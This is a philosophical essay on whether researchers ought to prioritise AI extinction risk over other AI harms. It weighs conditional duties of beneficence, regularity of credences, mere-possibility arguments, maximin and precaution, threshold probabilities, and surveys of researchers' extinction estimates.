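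Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, objects to the moral theory behind the argument. Effective altruists hold that people should use their resources to help others as much as possible. Pummer and Horton hoped to defend a conditional version of this view without consequentialism, which says we must always bring about the best outcome. Sinclair calls their alternative half-hearted because it still requires people to do the most good by default, and excuses them only when this would demand a large sacrifice. When two acts demand the same sacrifice, that excuse is unavailable, so a person who does either must choose the better one.

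A thoroughgoing non-consequentialist has no such default. On this view, duties arise from claims people have on one another. The second child in the collapsing building has a claim to rescue, and once you are giving up your arms anyway, losing them no longer defeats that claim. But if a donor owes nothing to the people whom either of two charities would help, the fact that one would do more good creates no duty to choose it, so the inference from rescue to charity fails. Sinclair allows that someone could rebuild the argument on claims alone. It would then depend on extensive, disputed duties of rescue, cover only aid to which people have a claim, and perhaps not always require helping the greater number.

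Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, offer a principle meant to suit thoroughgoing non-consequentialists. Under this principle, people have a claim to your aid if they are badly enough off and you can benefit them enough, and it is wrong to make a sacrifice to satisfy one set of claims when the same sacrifice would satisfy a weightier set. The principle answers the objection only if distant strangers have such claims on donors.

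Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, doubts that we can infer this from rescue cases. Ignoring a drowning child is a distinctive kind of wrong because it shows disregard for someone whose plight you have taken in. Distance does not matter. If George dials a wrong number and Roman, the stranger who answers, collapses during the call, George would do this kind of wrong by not calling an ambulance. But suppose a cyclist has warned the authorities for years that a child would slip through a faulty school gate and fall into a river. If the cyclist then fails to notice that a child has got through and is about to fall in, the cyclist does not do this kind of wrong. Sinclair thinks that people with a general knowledge of global poverty are more like the cyclist than like George.

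Inattention can be wrong, as when a parent doesn't check on a young child in the bath. Sinclair agrees, but replies that we expect parents to look out for their children, and that it would take further argument to show that we must look out for all strangers in the same way. Sinclair doesn't claim to have fully defended this account.

If Sinclair is right, the duty is at least as doubtful for AI work as for charity. People who work on extinction cannot pick out the individuals they might save, and people who audit hiring software rarely meet the applicants. Future people raise a further problem, because many of us think it isn't wrong to refrain from bringing happy people into existence, even if creating them would require no sacrifice. Pummer therefore allows readers to restrict the principle to failures to help existing people. A calculation like Gowers's, which counts only people now alive,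 could then still support a conditional duty, but the far larger totals that include everyone who might live later could not.

### Fairness work and extinction work

Even if the principle survives these objections, it applies to a choice between kinds of AI work only if the better work does much more good, requires little or no extra sacrifice, and does not conflict with other duties. All three conditions can hold. For example, a machine learning graduate might have two job offers from the same institute, both paying so much less than industry that she is morally permitted to refuse them. She is equally skilled at and interested in both jobs, and has made no promises to anyone. One project would make medical software safer and prevent 83 deaths in expectation. The other would cut the probability of extinction by one in a million, which in expectation would save 8,300 of the 8.3 billion people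 now alive.

The ratio is a hundred to one, as it was with the trains. The graduate may go into industry, but if she takes either job at the institute, it should be the one on extinction. This duty depends on the figures, which are invented. If the second project cut the probability of extinction by only one in a billion, it would save 8.3 people in expectation, and she would have to prefer the medical project.

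Suppose a researcher has spent ten years auditing hiring software for racial bias. To work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, she would have to retrain for two years on lower pay and abandon the project she cares about most. She has also promised a trade union that she will finish an audit. The promise gives her a special duty, so other things are not equal. Retraining and abandoning her project would be large sacrifices, and only the stronger and less plausible versions of Pummer's principle would require her to make them.

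Her skills also matter because they affect how much good she would do. Suppose an experienced alignment researcher would save 8,300 people in expectation, and she, as a newcomer, would save a hundredth of that, or 83. If her audits do as much good, she does not turn down a better option by choosing them. Comparing the importance of the two fields would not show this, because it depends on what she herself would achieve in each.

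The conditional duty doesn't apply to her, but it would if the differences were small. If she had the skills for both kinds of work, had promised nothing and merely found fairness a little more interesting, her preference would be like the sore throat. The duty may also apply to her money when it doesn't apply to her career, because she can donate to alignment research without retraining. Pummer notes that donors can usually divide their gifts. A strong attachment may permit them to give part of the money to a cause they love, but the rest should go where it does much more good.

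Pummer's clearest cases involve choices within a single cause. Someone who cares equally about several charities that fight blindness has no excuse for choosing one that does far less good than the others. Similarly, suppose an auditor could examine either of two hiring systems with equal effort, one used on ten thousand applicants and the other on ten million. If the harm to each applicant is similar, the auditor should examine the larger system. Work on fairness and work on extinction are much more likely to differ in how much they demand of the person choosing between them.

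Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues that conditional duties apply to only a narrow range of charitable giving, and concludes that effective altruists must defend fairly demanding duties to give in the first place. McMahan also finds this strategy plausible, but it would change the focus argument. If well-off people must make large sacrifices to prevent harm whether or not they have chosen to, the duty also covers the engineer who has no interest in AI risk, and the "if" clause is unnecessary. Without such a duty, premise (2) holds at most for people who already aim to prevent as much expected loss as possible and for people like the graduate, not for everyone who works on AI risk.

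### The next best work, or none

Suppose the institute offers the graduate a third job on the same terms, preventing terrorists from using AI to make weapons, which would save 830 people in expectation. Pummer extends conditional permissions to cases with several options. If you could save one, two or three children at the same sacrifice, you ought to save either all three or nobody. Once you have ruled out saving all three, you may save two or nobody, but not just one. The graduate therefore ought to take the extinction job or none of the three. If she rules out the extinction job, she may take the weapons job or go into industry, but she may not take the institute's remaining job. On Horton's stricter view, if she rules out the extinction job but is willing to accept the low salary, she ought to take the weapons job rather than go into industry.

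The permission to do the next best thing has limits. Suppose you could give up both arms to save one child's left arm, or make the same sacrifice to save that arm and also another child's life. Pummer suggests that saving only the arm may show such disrespect to the second child that it is morally worse than doing nothing. If so, someone who has ruled out the better rescue ought to do nothing. Defenders of the focus argument would have to show that less important AI work is likewise morally worse than doing nothing before they could tell people to stop doing it.

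Someone might still resign from the medical project just to avoid the wrong of doing less good than they could. Pummer considers the same worry about donors who would stop giving, and leaves two answers open. One is that stopping is permissible, though stopping for a bad reason may reflect badly on the person. The other is that stopping is permissible only for an appropriate reason, which could be avoiding the cost of giving but not escaping blame for giving badly. Neither answer is a reason to resign. The worry does not arise for the bias auditor if changing fields would require enough extra sacrifice to release her from the duty, because continuing her audits is then not wrong.

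## What follows if extinction is merely possible

The short form of the focus argument is about the worst "possible" outcome, whereas premise (4) requires extinction to be probable enough. The argument would be easier to defend if possibility were sufficient, because few people deny that AI could cause extinction, while estimates of how likely it is differ widely. Some writers treat possibility as sufficient. Whether they are right depends on what kind of possibility they mean, and on whether that kind implies a useful probability or can guide decisions without one.

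### Three kinds of possibility

An event is logically possible if a description of it contains no contradiction. It is logically possible that AI will exterminate us with robots that run forever without any source of energy, but it is not physically possible, because the laws of nature do not allow such robots. By contrast, no law of nature would stop an AI system from designing a deadly virus and paying someone to release it.

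An event is epistemically possible for a person if their evidence does not rule it out. Extinction from AI before 2100 is epistemically possible for almost everyone. Extinction from AI in 2020 is not epistemically possible, even if the laws of nature would have allowed it, because we know it didn't happen.

Something that nature forbids can also be epistemically possible. In 1969, some people feared that polywater, an alleged form of water, would spread by converting ordinary water and so destroy all life on Earth. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), recalls that its supposed properties were chemically implausible and that scientists soon showed it did not exist. Until then, the disaster was epistemically possible for people who knew too little chemistry to rule it out.

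Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, argues that every judgement about what is "really" possible rests on a judgement about what our knowledge rules out. Someone who says an event is really possible claims that our knowledge does not exclude it and that this knowledge includes everything anyone could know about it. The second claim is very hard to defend for AI systems that nobody has built yet. "AI could cause extinction" is therefore best understood as a claim about our evidence. An outcome is a mere possibility if nobody has either ruled it out or supported any probability for it.

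### From possibility to a credence above zero

Many philosophers have thought that a rational person must have a credence above zero in anything that is possible. This principle, called regularity, has different versions for different kinds of possibility. In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek rejects the version about logical possibility, which would require some confidence that Clinton is the number 17. He thinks the most plausible version is about live possibilities, such as things a person isn't certain are false.

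*Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014) sets out four arguments for the principle. Two depend on how people learn. On the standard account, someone who learns B replaces their credence in A with the conditional probability P(A | B), which is P(A and B) / P(B). If P(A) is 0, the numerator is 0 too, so someone who starts with a credence of 0 in extinction from AI will keep it after learning any evidence that has a positive probability. David Lewis called this a stubborn refusal to believe. If P(B) is 0, the fraction is undefined, so the formula doesn't determine what credence someone who learns B should have in A.

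The third argument, from Brian Skyrms, is about bets. If your credence in A is 0, you should think it fair to promise someone a dollar if A is true and ask for nothing in return. But you could lose a dollar this way and could not gain anything. The fourth argument is that we give contradictions a credence of 0, so giving a live possibility the same credence seems to treat the two as equally likely.

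The main objection comes from cases with infinitely many possibilities. If someone throws a dart at random at a board, its exact centre could land on the vertical line that divides the board in half. That line lies inside a strip covering a tenth of the board, so the probability of hitting it is below 1/10. It also lies inside a strip covering a thousandth of the board, and inside ever narrower strips without end. The only ordinary number small enough to be the probability is therefore 0, even though the dart could land on the line.

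Lewis and Skyrms replied that the credence should be infinitesimal, greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Hájek describes an arms race in which defenders of regularity add new numbers and opponents respond by constructing a larger set of possibilities. Alexander Pruss proved that opponents can always win, because regularity fails whenever there are more possibilities than values to give them.

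Easwaran objects that infinitesimals draw distinctions that don't correspond to anything in a person's beliefs, and he replies to the four arguments without using infinitesimals. Other accounts of conditional credence remain defined when P(B) is 0, and they allow someone to move from a credence of 0 to a high one. A person can refuse Skyrms's bet because they could lose it but not win it, even though its expected value is exactly 0. A full description of someone's beliefs includes what they regard as possible as well as their credences, so it can distinguish a live possibility from a contradiction when both have a credence of 0. Easwaran does not consider this a definitive refutation of regularity. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, shows that the claim that rational credences are ordinary numbers is inconsistent with three other claims about rational confidence, two of which philosophers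 have defended.

Some philosophers who give up regularity keep a weaker principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Comparative Regularity. Under this principle, anyone who compares a contingent claim with a logical falsehood ought to judge the contingent claim more probable, even if both have a credence of 0. The principle only ranks claims, so it doesn't supply the numerical probability needed to calculate an expected loss.

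The focus argument doesn't require regularity to hold without exception. The counterexamples concern events such as hitting one exact line, whereas extinction from AI could happen in many different ways. Someone who rejects regularity because of the dart can still agree that a credence of exactly 0 in extinction from AI would be unreasonable.

### How small a credence above zero can be

Regularity requires very little, which is a problem for the focus argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses the example of the claim that a certain sentence rules the universe. A credence of 0 in this claim violates regularity, but a credence of 0.999 does not. Regularity excludes only 0, so a person can have any other credence, however small.

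The table shows the expected number of deaths for several credences in extinction, if eight billion people are alive. All of them satisfy regularity.

| Credence in extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |

In the last row, even work certain to remove the whole danger would save 8 × 10⁻²¹ lives in expectation. A bicycle helmet with a one-in-a-million chance of saving its owner would do more than a hundred trillion times as much good. Counting future people would raise the figures but would not set a lower bound, because for any finite number of lives N, a credence below 1/N makes the expected loss less than one life. An infinitesimal credence makes the expected loss smaller still, since multiplying it by any finite number of lives gives an infinitesimal.

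Some people may also have no credence in extinction at all, not even zero. Hájek argues that rational people can have such gaps, and mentions the view that we cannot assign probabilities to our own free choices while we are making them. The head of an AI company deciding whether to release a dangerous system might be in this position, though onlookers could still estimate what the company will do. Expected-value theory yields no result when a credence is missing, so premise (2) cannot be used to work out where people with this gap should work.

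### Arguments that stop at possibility

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, an undated blog post, openly relies on possibility. It argues that AI is likely to change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began, and that rapid change is hard to steer, especially when powerful countries, companies and AI systems have different goals. It concludes that the change could be extremely bad for human flourishing. The post does not estimate how likely extinction is. It argues that the possibility should be enough and that debates about precise probabilities are a distraction at best.

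Whether the mere possibility of extinction is enough to justify an action depends on the action. The post recommends governments and AI companies that can respond sanely to surprises, a deeper understanding of the technology, peace, the rule of law, and mutually beneficial trade with AI systems. These would be useful whether or not AI threatens extinction, so a person can support them without knowing how likely it is. The focus argument, by contrast, recommends giving up other useful work for the sake of one outcome. The post's conclusion also covers any future that is very bad for people, not only extinction. And the word "nontrivial" in its title suggests a danger above some minimum size, which possibility alone does not establish.

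*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by defining a risk as "a nonzero probability that something will go wrong". Häggström defends the argument that a superintelligent AI could have any goal, including one whose pursuit would kill us. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had objected that such a system could reason about ethics and would give up harmful goals. Häggström answers that this would happen only if there are objective moral truths, sufficiently intelligent agents can discover them, and those who discover them are bound to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three conditions hold but gives this a probability between 0 and 1, which lowers the probability of catastrophe without reducing it to zero. Superintelligent AI therefore still poses an existential risk under this definition.

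The inference works, but it would work equally well if the remaining probability were 10⁻³⁰. It shows that Müller and Cannon's objection does not eliminate the risk, but not how large the risk is. In a footnote, Häggström warns readers not to take "nonzero" to mean "very small", and gives a personal estimate of roughly 10% for an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Häggström bases that figure on a separate, book-length argument. Anyone who wants to use the paper to support premise (4) needs the 10% estimate and has to defend it.

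### Hansson on mere possibility arguments

Perhaps possibilities can guide decisions without any probabilities. Hansson has studied this question most closely. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, discusses nanotechnology, whose critics feared self-replicating machines that might replace the human race. Nobody knew whether such machines were feasible or what they would look like, so risk analysts could not calculate meaningful probabilities. People argued from possibilities instead, and Hansson calls the result a mere possibility argument:

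- A can lead to B.
- B should not happen.
- So A should not happen.

Enthusiasts use a positive version, in which A can lead to something good, so A should happen.

Such arguments are sometimes reasonable. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone says, "Don't, it may be loaded." Nobody has any reason to think that it is loaded, but the visitor should still put it down, because he gives up nothing of value by doing so. Hansson contrasts this with the argument that research on tiny devices that deliver drugs inside the body should stop because they might have toxic effects that doctors discover only years later. That argument is much weaker, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments, and patients could lose a great deal if the research stopped.

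But anyone can construct an unlimited number of these arguments. Almost anything we do could start a quarrel that ends in a war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson warns against acting only on the possibilities somebody happens to have mentioned, or collecting only those that support what we already think. Hansson adds that the selection is especially likely to be biased when people with money or strong feelings have mobilised on only one side.

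Hansson's remedy is to search for possibilities that point in the opposite direction, then scrutinize all the possibilities scientifically. Two symmetry tests compare those that survive, and further criteria identify the most serious.

The basic argument, applied to AI, is that advanced AI can cause human extinction, so nobody should build it. But AI might also prevent human extinction, for example by designing a vaccine in time to stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone.

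Scientists can sometimes eliminate a possibility, as they did with polywater, or define it well enough to manage it. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. By February 1975 they had concluded that the dangers were manageable, and they resumed the experiments with safeguards. Hansson thinks that decision was right and notes that some activists still describe genetic modification as a largely unknown and potentially disastrous technology. Scientists may likewise be able to exclude particular routes from AI to extinction, but no single experiment could exclude all of them, because they involve systems that do not exist yet. The same is true of the ways AI could prevent an extinction, so both possibilities remain after scientific scrutiny.

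In the test of alternative effects, which is one of the symmetry tests, we ask whether the same action could have an opposite effect that is at least as plausible and important. If we know nothing about the probabilities, we have no basis for calling extinction from AI more plausible than rescue by AI, and the same number of lives is at stake. The argument against building AI therefore fails this test. When the two effects matter equally, the test only cancels the argument and does not show that anyone should build AI.

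The test of alternative causes is whether the bad effect is just as plausible without the action. Hansson's example is a "nano divide" between people who have access to nanotechnology and people who do not. Any useful new technology could create such a divide, so it is no reason to avoid nanotechnology in particular. The case for avoiding AI does better on this test, because a machine that pursues its own goals against human resistance is a danger specific to AI. But humanity could also die out without AI, in a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the mere possibility of extinction from AI is not enough to show that avoiding AI would make extinction any less plausible.

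The focus argument recommends a kind of work rather than a ban, so it needs the positive version, which says we should do specialised work because it can prevent extinction. The same two tests apply to this version. Safety research might make AI more useful, speed up its development and bring on the disaster sooner. Other work might also prevent extinction. For example, inspectors a government hires to check recruitment software might later stop a dangerous system.

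Hansson discusses a close parallel, desalination. Enthusiasts said nanotechnology could make it cheap, but biotechnology might do so instead, and nobody knew which would. Without a credible outline of a technical solution, the prospect of cheap desalination supports research in general and gives no special reason to fund nanotechnology. Similarly, defenders of the focus argument need to defend premise (5) by giving a credible outline of how specialised work would prevent extinction.

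People who favor focusing on extinction can reply that research on controlling advanced AI is surely more likely to prevent extinction than an audit of recruitment software is. This is a good reply, but it relies on comparing probabilities. Hansson describes the same shift from possibility to probability in a conversation about smoking. One person warns that cigarettes can kill, and the other answers that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can too. The first then points out that about half of smokers die early because they smoke, and the argument no longer depends on mere possibility. People who cite forecasts of AI extinction make the same shift, and the rest of their case depends on how good the forecasts are.

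Hansson's criteria for serious cases include novelty, effects without limits in space or time, and interference with complex systems in balance. Extinction from AI easily meets the first two, because we have no experience of machines more capable than ourselves and extinction would be worldwide and permanent. It plausibly meets the third, since such machines could disrupt economies, politics and ecosystems. This is a good reason to investigate the possibility more closely than most others. But an engineered pandemic that only AI could stop would meet the criteria about as well, so they give us no basis for ranking one possibility above the other.

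The full procedure also includes hypothetical retrospection, which means looking for a decision we could defend afterwards however things turned out. Nobody could look back on an extinction, but we can still imagine having to justify our choice. It would be hard to defend ignoring extinction completely, or to tell people harmed by biased software that we ignored them because of a danger we couldn't assign a probability to. This favours doing some of each kind of work.

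Betz calls arguments weak and preliminary if they consider only some of each option's possible effects, because fuller analysis will make them obsolete. Such arguments may still justify precautions that require little sacrifice. If a laboratory can disconnect an untested AI system from the internet in five minutes and lose nothing, "you never know what it might do" is a good enough reason to do so, just as it was with the pistol. Choosing a research field or spending a foundation's budget requires a larger sacrifice, because the time and money could have prevented other harm.

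### Choosing by the worst case

Decision theorists also have exact rules for choosing without probabilities. The best known is maximin, under which we choose the act whose worst outcome is least bad.

| | Calm sea | Storm | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| Train | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Maximin selects the train whether a storm is likely or has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. In the second case, the ferry's expected value is almost 10, twice the train's. Hansson (2016), in *Evaluating the Uncertainties*, objects to any rule that always excludes some type of information, because that information will be relevant to some decisions. Maximin is such a rule, since it excludes probabilities even when we have them.

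Maximin does not support the focus argument, although both concentrate on the worst possible outcome. The rule compares acts by their worst outcomes, and extinction is possible whichever work we choose. In the next table, extinction has a value of −1,000. If humanity survives, the other harms from AI have a value of −10 if nobody works on them and −3 if somebody does.

| | AI causes extinction whatever we do | AI causes extinction unless specialised work prevents it | AI does not threaten extinction |
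|---|---|---|---|
| Work on extinction | −1,000 | −10 | −10 |
| Work on other harms | −1,000 | −1,000 | −3 |

The worst outcome in both rows is −1,000, so maximin favours neither kind of work. A worldwide ban on AI would not break the tie, since a pandemic or a nuclear war could still kill everyone. We could exclude these possibilities as too remote, but then we would be using a rough estimate of probability to decide what counts as possible. Betz cites Hansson's remark that where we draw this line can affect a decision as much as the rule we choose.

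A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes. In the table these are −10 for work on extinction and −1,000 for work on other harms, so leximin favours work on extinction. But this result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we merge the first two columns into one, "AI threatens extinction", and enter the worst outcome for each row, both entries are −1,000. The second-worst outcomes are then −10 for work on extinction and −3 for work on other harms, so leximin favours work on other harms.

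The Hurwicz criterion scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. With equal weights, work on extinction scores −505 and work on other harms scores −501.5, so work on other harms ranks higher. It ranks higher whenever the best outcome has any weight, because the worst outcomes are equal and its best outcome is better.

### Precaution against catastrophes

In a common version of the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against a serious threat. If we apply this to every threat, it can forbid the precautions themselves, since they may also be dangerous. A ban on AI, for example, could prevent the discovery of a life-saving vaccine. Several writers have therefore limited the principle to catastrophes.

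In a 2006 paper that Betz cites, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner recommends maximin only when four conditions hold. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The alternatives they reject must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic in some sense, which excludes fantasies.

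The focus argument has trouble meeting the second condition, that people care little about doing better than the guaranteed minimum. If extinction is possible under every option, that minimum is extinction, and people care a great deal about doing better than that. The last condition requires a realistic threat, so it isn't enough that nobody has ruled extinction out. Defenders would need evidence about how AI could cause extinction, though perhaps not a numerical probability.

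They could answer that a decision-maker should consider only catastrophes that the decision itself might cause. This is sensible for some decisions. A company deciding whether to give an untested AI system control of a virus laboratory can ignore asteroids and nuclear war, which are possible either way. Refusing then has a tolerable worst case, so the principle supports refusing. But someone choosing between research on extinction and research on bias wouldn't cause an extinction by choosing bias. At most they would fail to prevent one, which might also happen if they chose to work on extinction.

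The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends weaker conditions, under which the principle applies more often. But these conditions cannot make extinction avoidable when every option leaves it possible.

Another approach is to minimise the probability of catastrophe. Betz reports that Martin Peterson found a problem with this approach when some harms are worse than others. Suppose that extinction and a lesser catastrophe, which would kill a tenth of humanity, each have a probability of 1%. A treaty would halve the probability of extinction and double that of the lesser catastrophe. The total probability of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 2.5%, so minimising that probability would mean rejecting the treaty. Yet with eight billion people alive, expected deaths would fall from 88 million to 56 million. A defender of the focus argument should want the treaty, but can explain why only by considering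 the number of deaths as well as the probabilities.

### "Big bang, low bar"

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. On this principle, even a very small probability of extinction is enough to warrant attention. Price mainly criticizes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday because AI already poses risks today. Price thinks *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss such a large danger with the certainty required.

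Ordinary institutions adjust their standards in this way. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms so that they miss as few heart attacks as possible. Criminal courts do the reverse, and acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting the innocent.

Price's example of failure is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that the cold could make the booster rockets' rubber seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers reported aiming for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches.

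Price then uses airline safety to propose a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction from AI. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day. If about three a year end in a serious accident, that is roughly one accident per 10 million flights. In a world of eight billion people, a one-in-10-million risk of extinction means 800 expected deaths.

The comparison with flying is lenient on AI because extinction would kill far more people than a plane crash. If a serious accident kills 200 people, each flight carries an expected loss of 0.00002 deaths. To match that, the probability of extinction would have to be about 2.5 in a million billion. This fits Price's description of the bar as an upper limit, but the answer depends heavily on whether we hold constant the probability of disaster or the expected number of deaths.

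Price considers the objection that engineers had real evidence for their probabilities, whereas nobody has any for AI. Price replies that the difference is one of degree. NASA had no large statistical trials of the Shuttle either, and risk managers regularly work with imprecise, contested expert estimates. They have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options.

This is a fair reply to people who demand measured frequencies. It also supports Price's challenge to those who dismiss the danger to say how sure they are that they haven't made a mistake. Low official estimates have been wrong before. An American reactor study of 1975 predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor). Hansson counts ten in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one in 1,500. Anyone who puts extinction from AI below 1 in 10 million needs an argument much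 more reliable than that study. But their failure to supply one would not show that the probability is high, or even above the bar.

Another objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that the principle would forbid almost anything if someone alleged a large enough disaster. Price concedes that this is reasonable and that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, but adds that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. The defence therefore depends on those estimates, and someone who could show only that extinction is possible could not use it.

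Some critics also find it unfair that people who dismiss the danger should bear a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it. Price answers that wrongly ignoring a threat of extinction would be far worse than wrongly worrying about one. That is true if worrying does little harm. But if worry led governments to block an AI system that would have stopped a deadly pandemic, the false alarm could be catastrophic. The principle of "big bang, low bar" applies to that possibility too, so it gives us a reason to examine both risks.

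Finally, a risk can clear Price's bar for being taken seriously without deserving priority. Price recommends addressing AI's short-term and long-term dangers together, and compares focusing on either one alone to tying a hand behind our back. If extinction from AI has a probability of one in a million, which is ten times Price's bar, the expected death toll is 8,000, and a government would be reckless to ignore it. Whether it should come first depends on the threshold probability, which in turn depends on how many of those deaths the work could prevent and how many people the same effort would save elsewhere.

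## How probable extinction must be for the argument to work

Premise (4) is that extinction is probable enough for work on it to prevent more expected loss than other work would. How probable extinction must be depends on how likely the harm addressed by the other work is, how bad that harm would be compared with extinction, and which of the two is easier to prevent.

### The threshold formula

Suppose that AI has a probability p of causing extinction, which would be a loss of L, and a probability q of causing some lesser harm, which would be a loss of M. The same amount of work could remove either a share r of the first risk or a share s of the second, so r and s measure the tractability of the two problems. Extinction carries an expected loss of pL, and work on it prevents rpL. Work on the lesser harm prevents sqM. Extinction work therefore prevents more if

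rpL > sqM.

Dividing both sides by rL gives

p > q × (M/L) × (s/r).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability. Both probabilities must cover the same period. The lesser harm must be the one where the work would otherwise do the most good, since doing more good than a poor alternative wouldn't show that extinction should come first.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that kills ten million people, while extinction would kill all 8.3 billion people now alive. If the two risks are equally tractable, the threshold is 0.2 × (10 million / 8.3 billion), or about 0.024% (roughly 1 in 4,150). If the lesser risk is 100 times more tractable, the threshold is about 2.4%. A large difference in tractability is plausible, because a hospital can measure whether a safeguard reduces errors in its software, while nobody can directly measure whether a safeguard has made extinction less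 likely.

The threshold also varies enormously with the lesser harm, as recent forecasts show. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey of experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The table uses some of these figures, but its rows are illustrations rather than estimates because it counts only deaths and takes the lowest death toll that would qualify.

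| Lesser harm | Probability (q) | Deaths (M) | Threshold if equally tractable | Threshold if the lesser harm is 100 times more tractable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 62% | 50 | 0.00000037% | 0.000037% |
| Large disaster | 10% | 1 million | 0.0012% | 0.12% |
| Disaster in the example above | 20% | 10 million | 0.024% | 2.4% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity | 10% | 830 million | 1% | 100% |

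In the bottom right-hand cell, extinction work could not come out ahead even if extinction were certain. But it is hard to imagine work against extinction that would do nothing to prevent the death of a tenth of humanity. If extinction work also removes a share t of the lesser risk, the condition becomes

p > q × (M/L) × (s − t)/r.

In the ten-million example, if extinction work reduced the lesser risk by nine-tenths as much as specialised work would, the higher threshold would fall from 2.4% to 0.24%. If t were as large as s, extinction work would be at least as good as specialised work even if p were zero, but only because it reduced the lesser risk.

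People who defend the focus argument by expected value must therefore believe that extinction has at least some minimum probability, but they need not think it likely. With the lower threshold, someone could be 99.9% sure that AI will not cause extinction and still put work on extinction first without contradicting themselves. Counting future generations would make L larger and lower the threshold towards zero.

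Even if the benefit is stated in percentage points, as Gowers did, the argument still requires a minimum probability of extinction, because work cannot remove more risk than there is. More generally, r cannot be greater than 1, so p must always exceed q × (M/L) × s. If work on the ten-million disaster would remove 1% of that risk, the probability of extinction must be above about 1 in 415,000, however effective the work to prevent extinction is.

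### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts has run four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It conducted the newest in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

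In its general question, AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also asked two variants, and 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three questions gave at least 10%. The political commentator Richard Hanania reports that the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1%, 10% and 25%.

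At least three-quarters of these researchers gave answers above the 0.024% threshold, and more than half gave answers above the 2.4% one. These answers are upper limits for premise (4), because the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction. For example, a respondent who answers 10% and attributes a quarter of that to extinction gives extinction a probability of 2.5%, just above the higher threshold. The general question also has no time limit, whereas forecasts of lesser harms usually cover a few years or decades.

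Researchers' answers vary widely around the median. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the 1,321 answers to the same question in the 2023 round and found that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. In that round, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

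Critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives evidence against a large effect in 2023. The invitation said the topic was the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and about 95% of the people who answered one question finished the survey. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. This is good evidence that the median was not due to people already committed to worrying about AI, though it does not show that the respondents were right.

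People who select themselves for their interest in the subject give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among an audience at Harvard University, before the event began, on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The added word "unimpeded" and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the difference. The AI Impacts sample probably underrepresents staff at frontier AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey recruits.

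A high estimate of extinction risk did not always go with putting extinction first. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents in the newest round thought the spread of false information through AI deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone could consistently give both answers if they expected the worst dangers to come later or to be hard to prevent, but the survey had no question about where one more unit of work would do the most good.

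### Forecasting panels

People with a record of accurate forecasting tend to give lower numbers. The 0.38% estimate of extinction through AI by the end of the century, which The Irish Times reported in 2026, comes from a tournament for superforecasters and subject experts. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so the forecasts predate ChatGPT.

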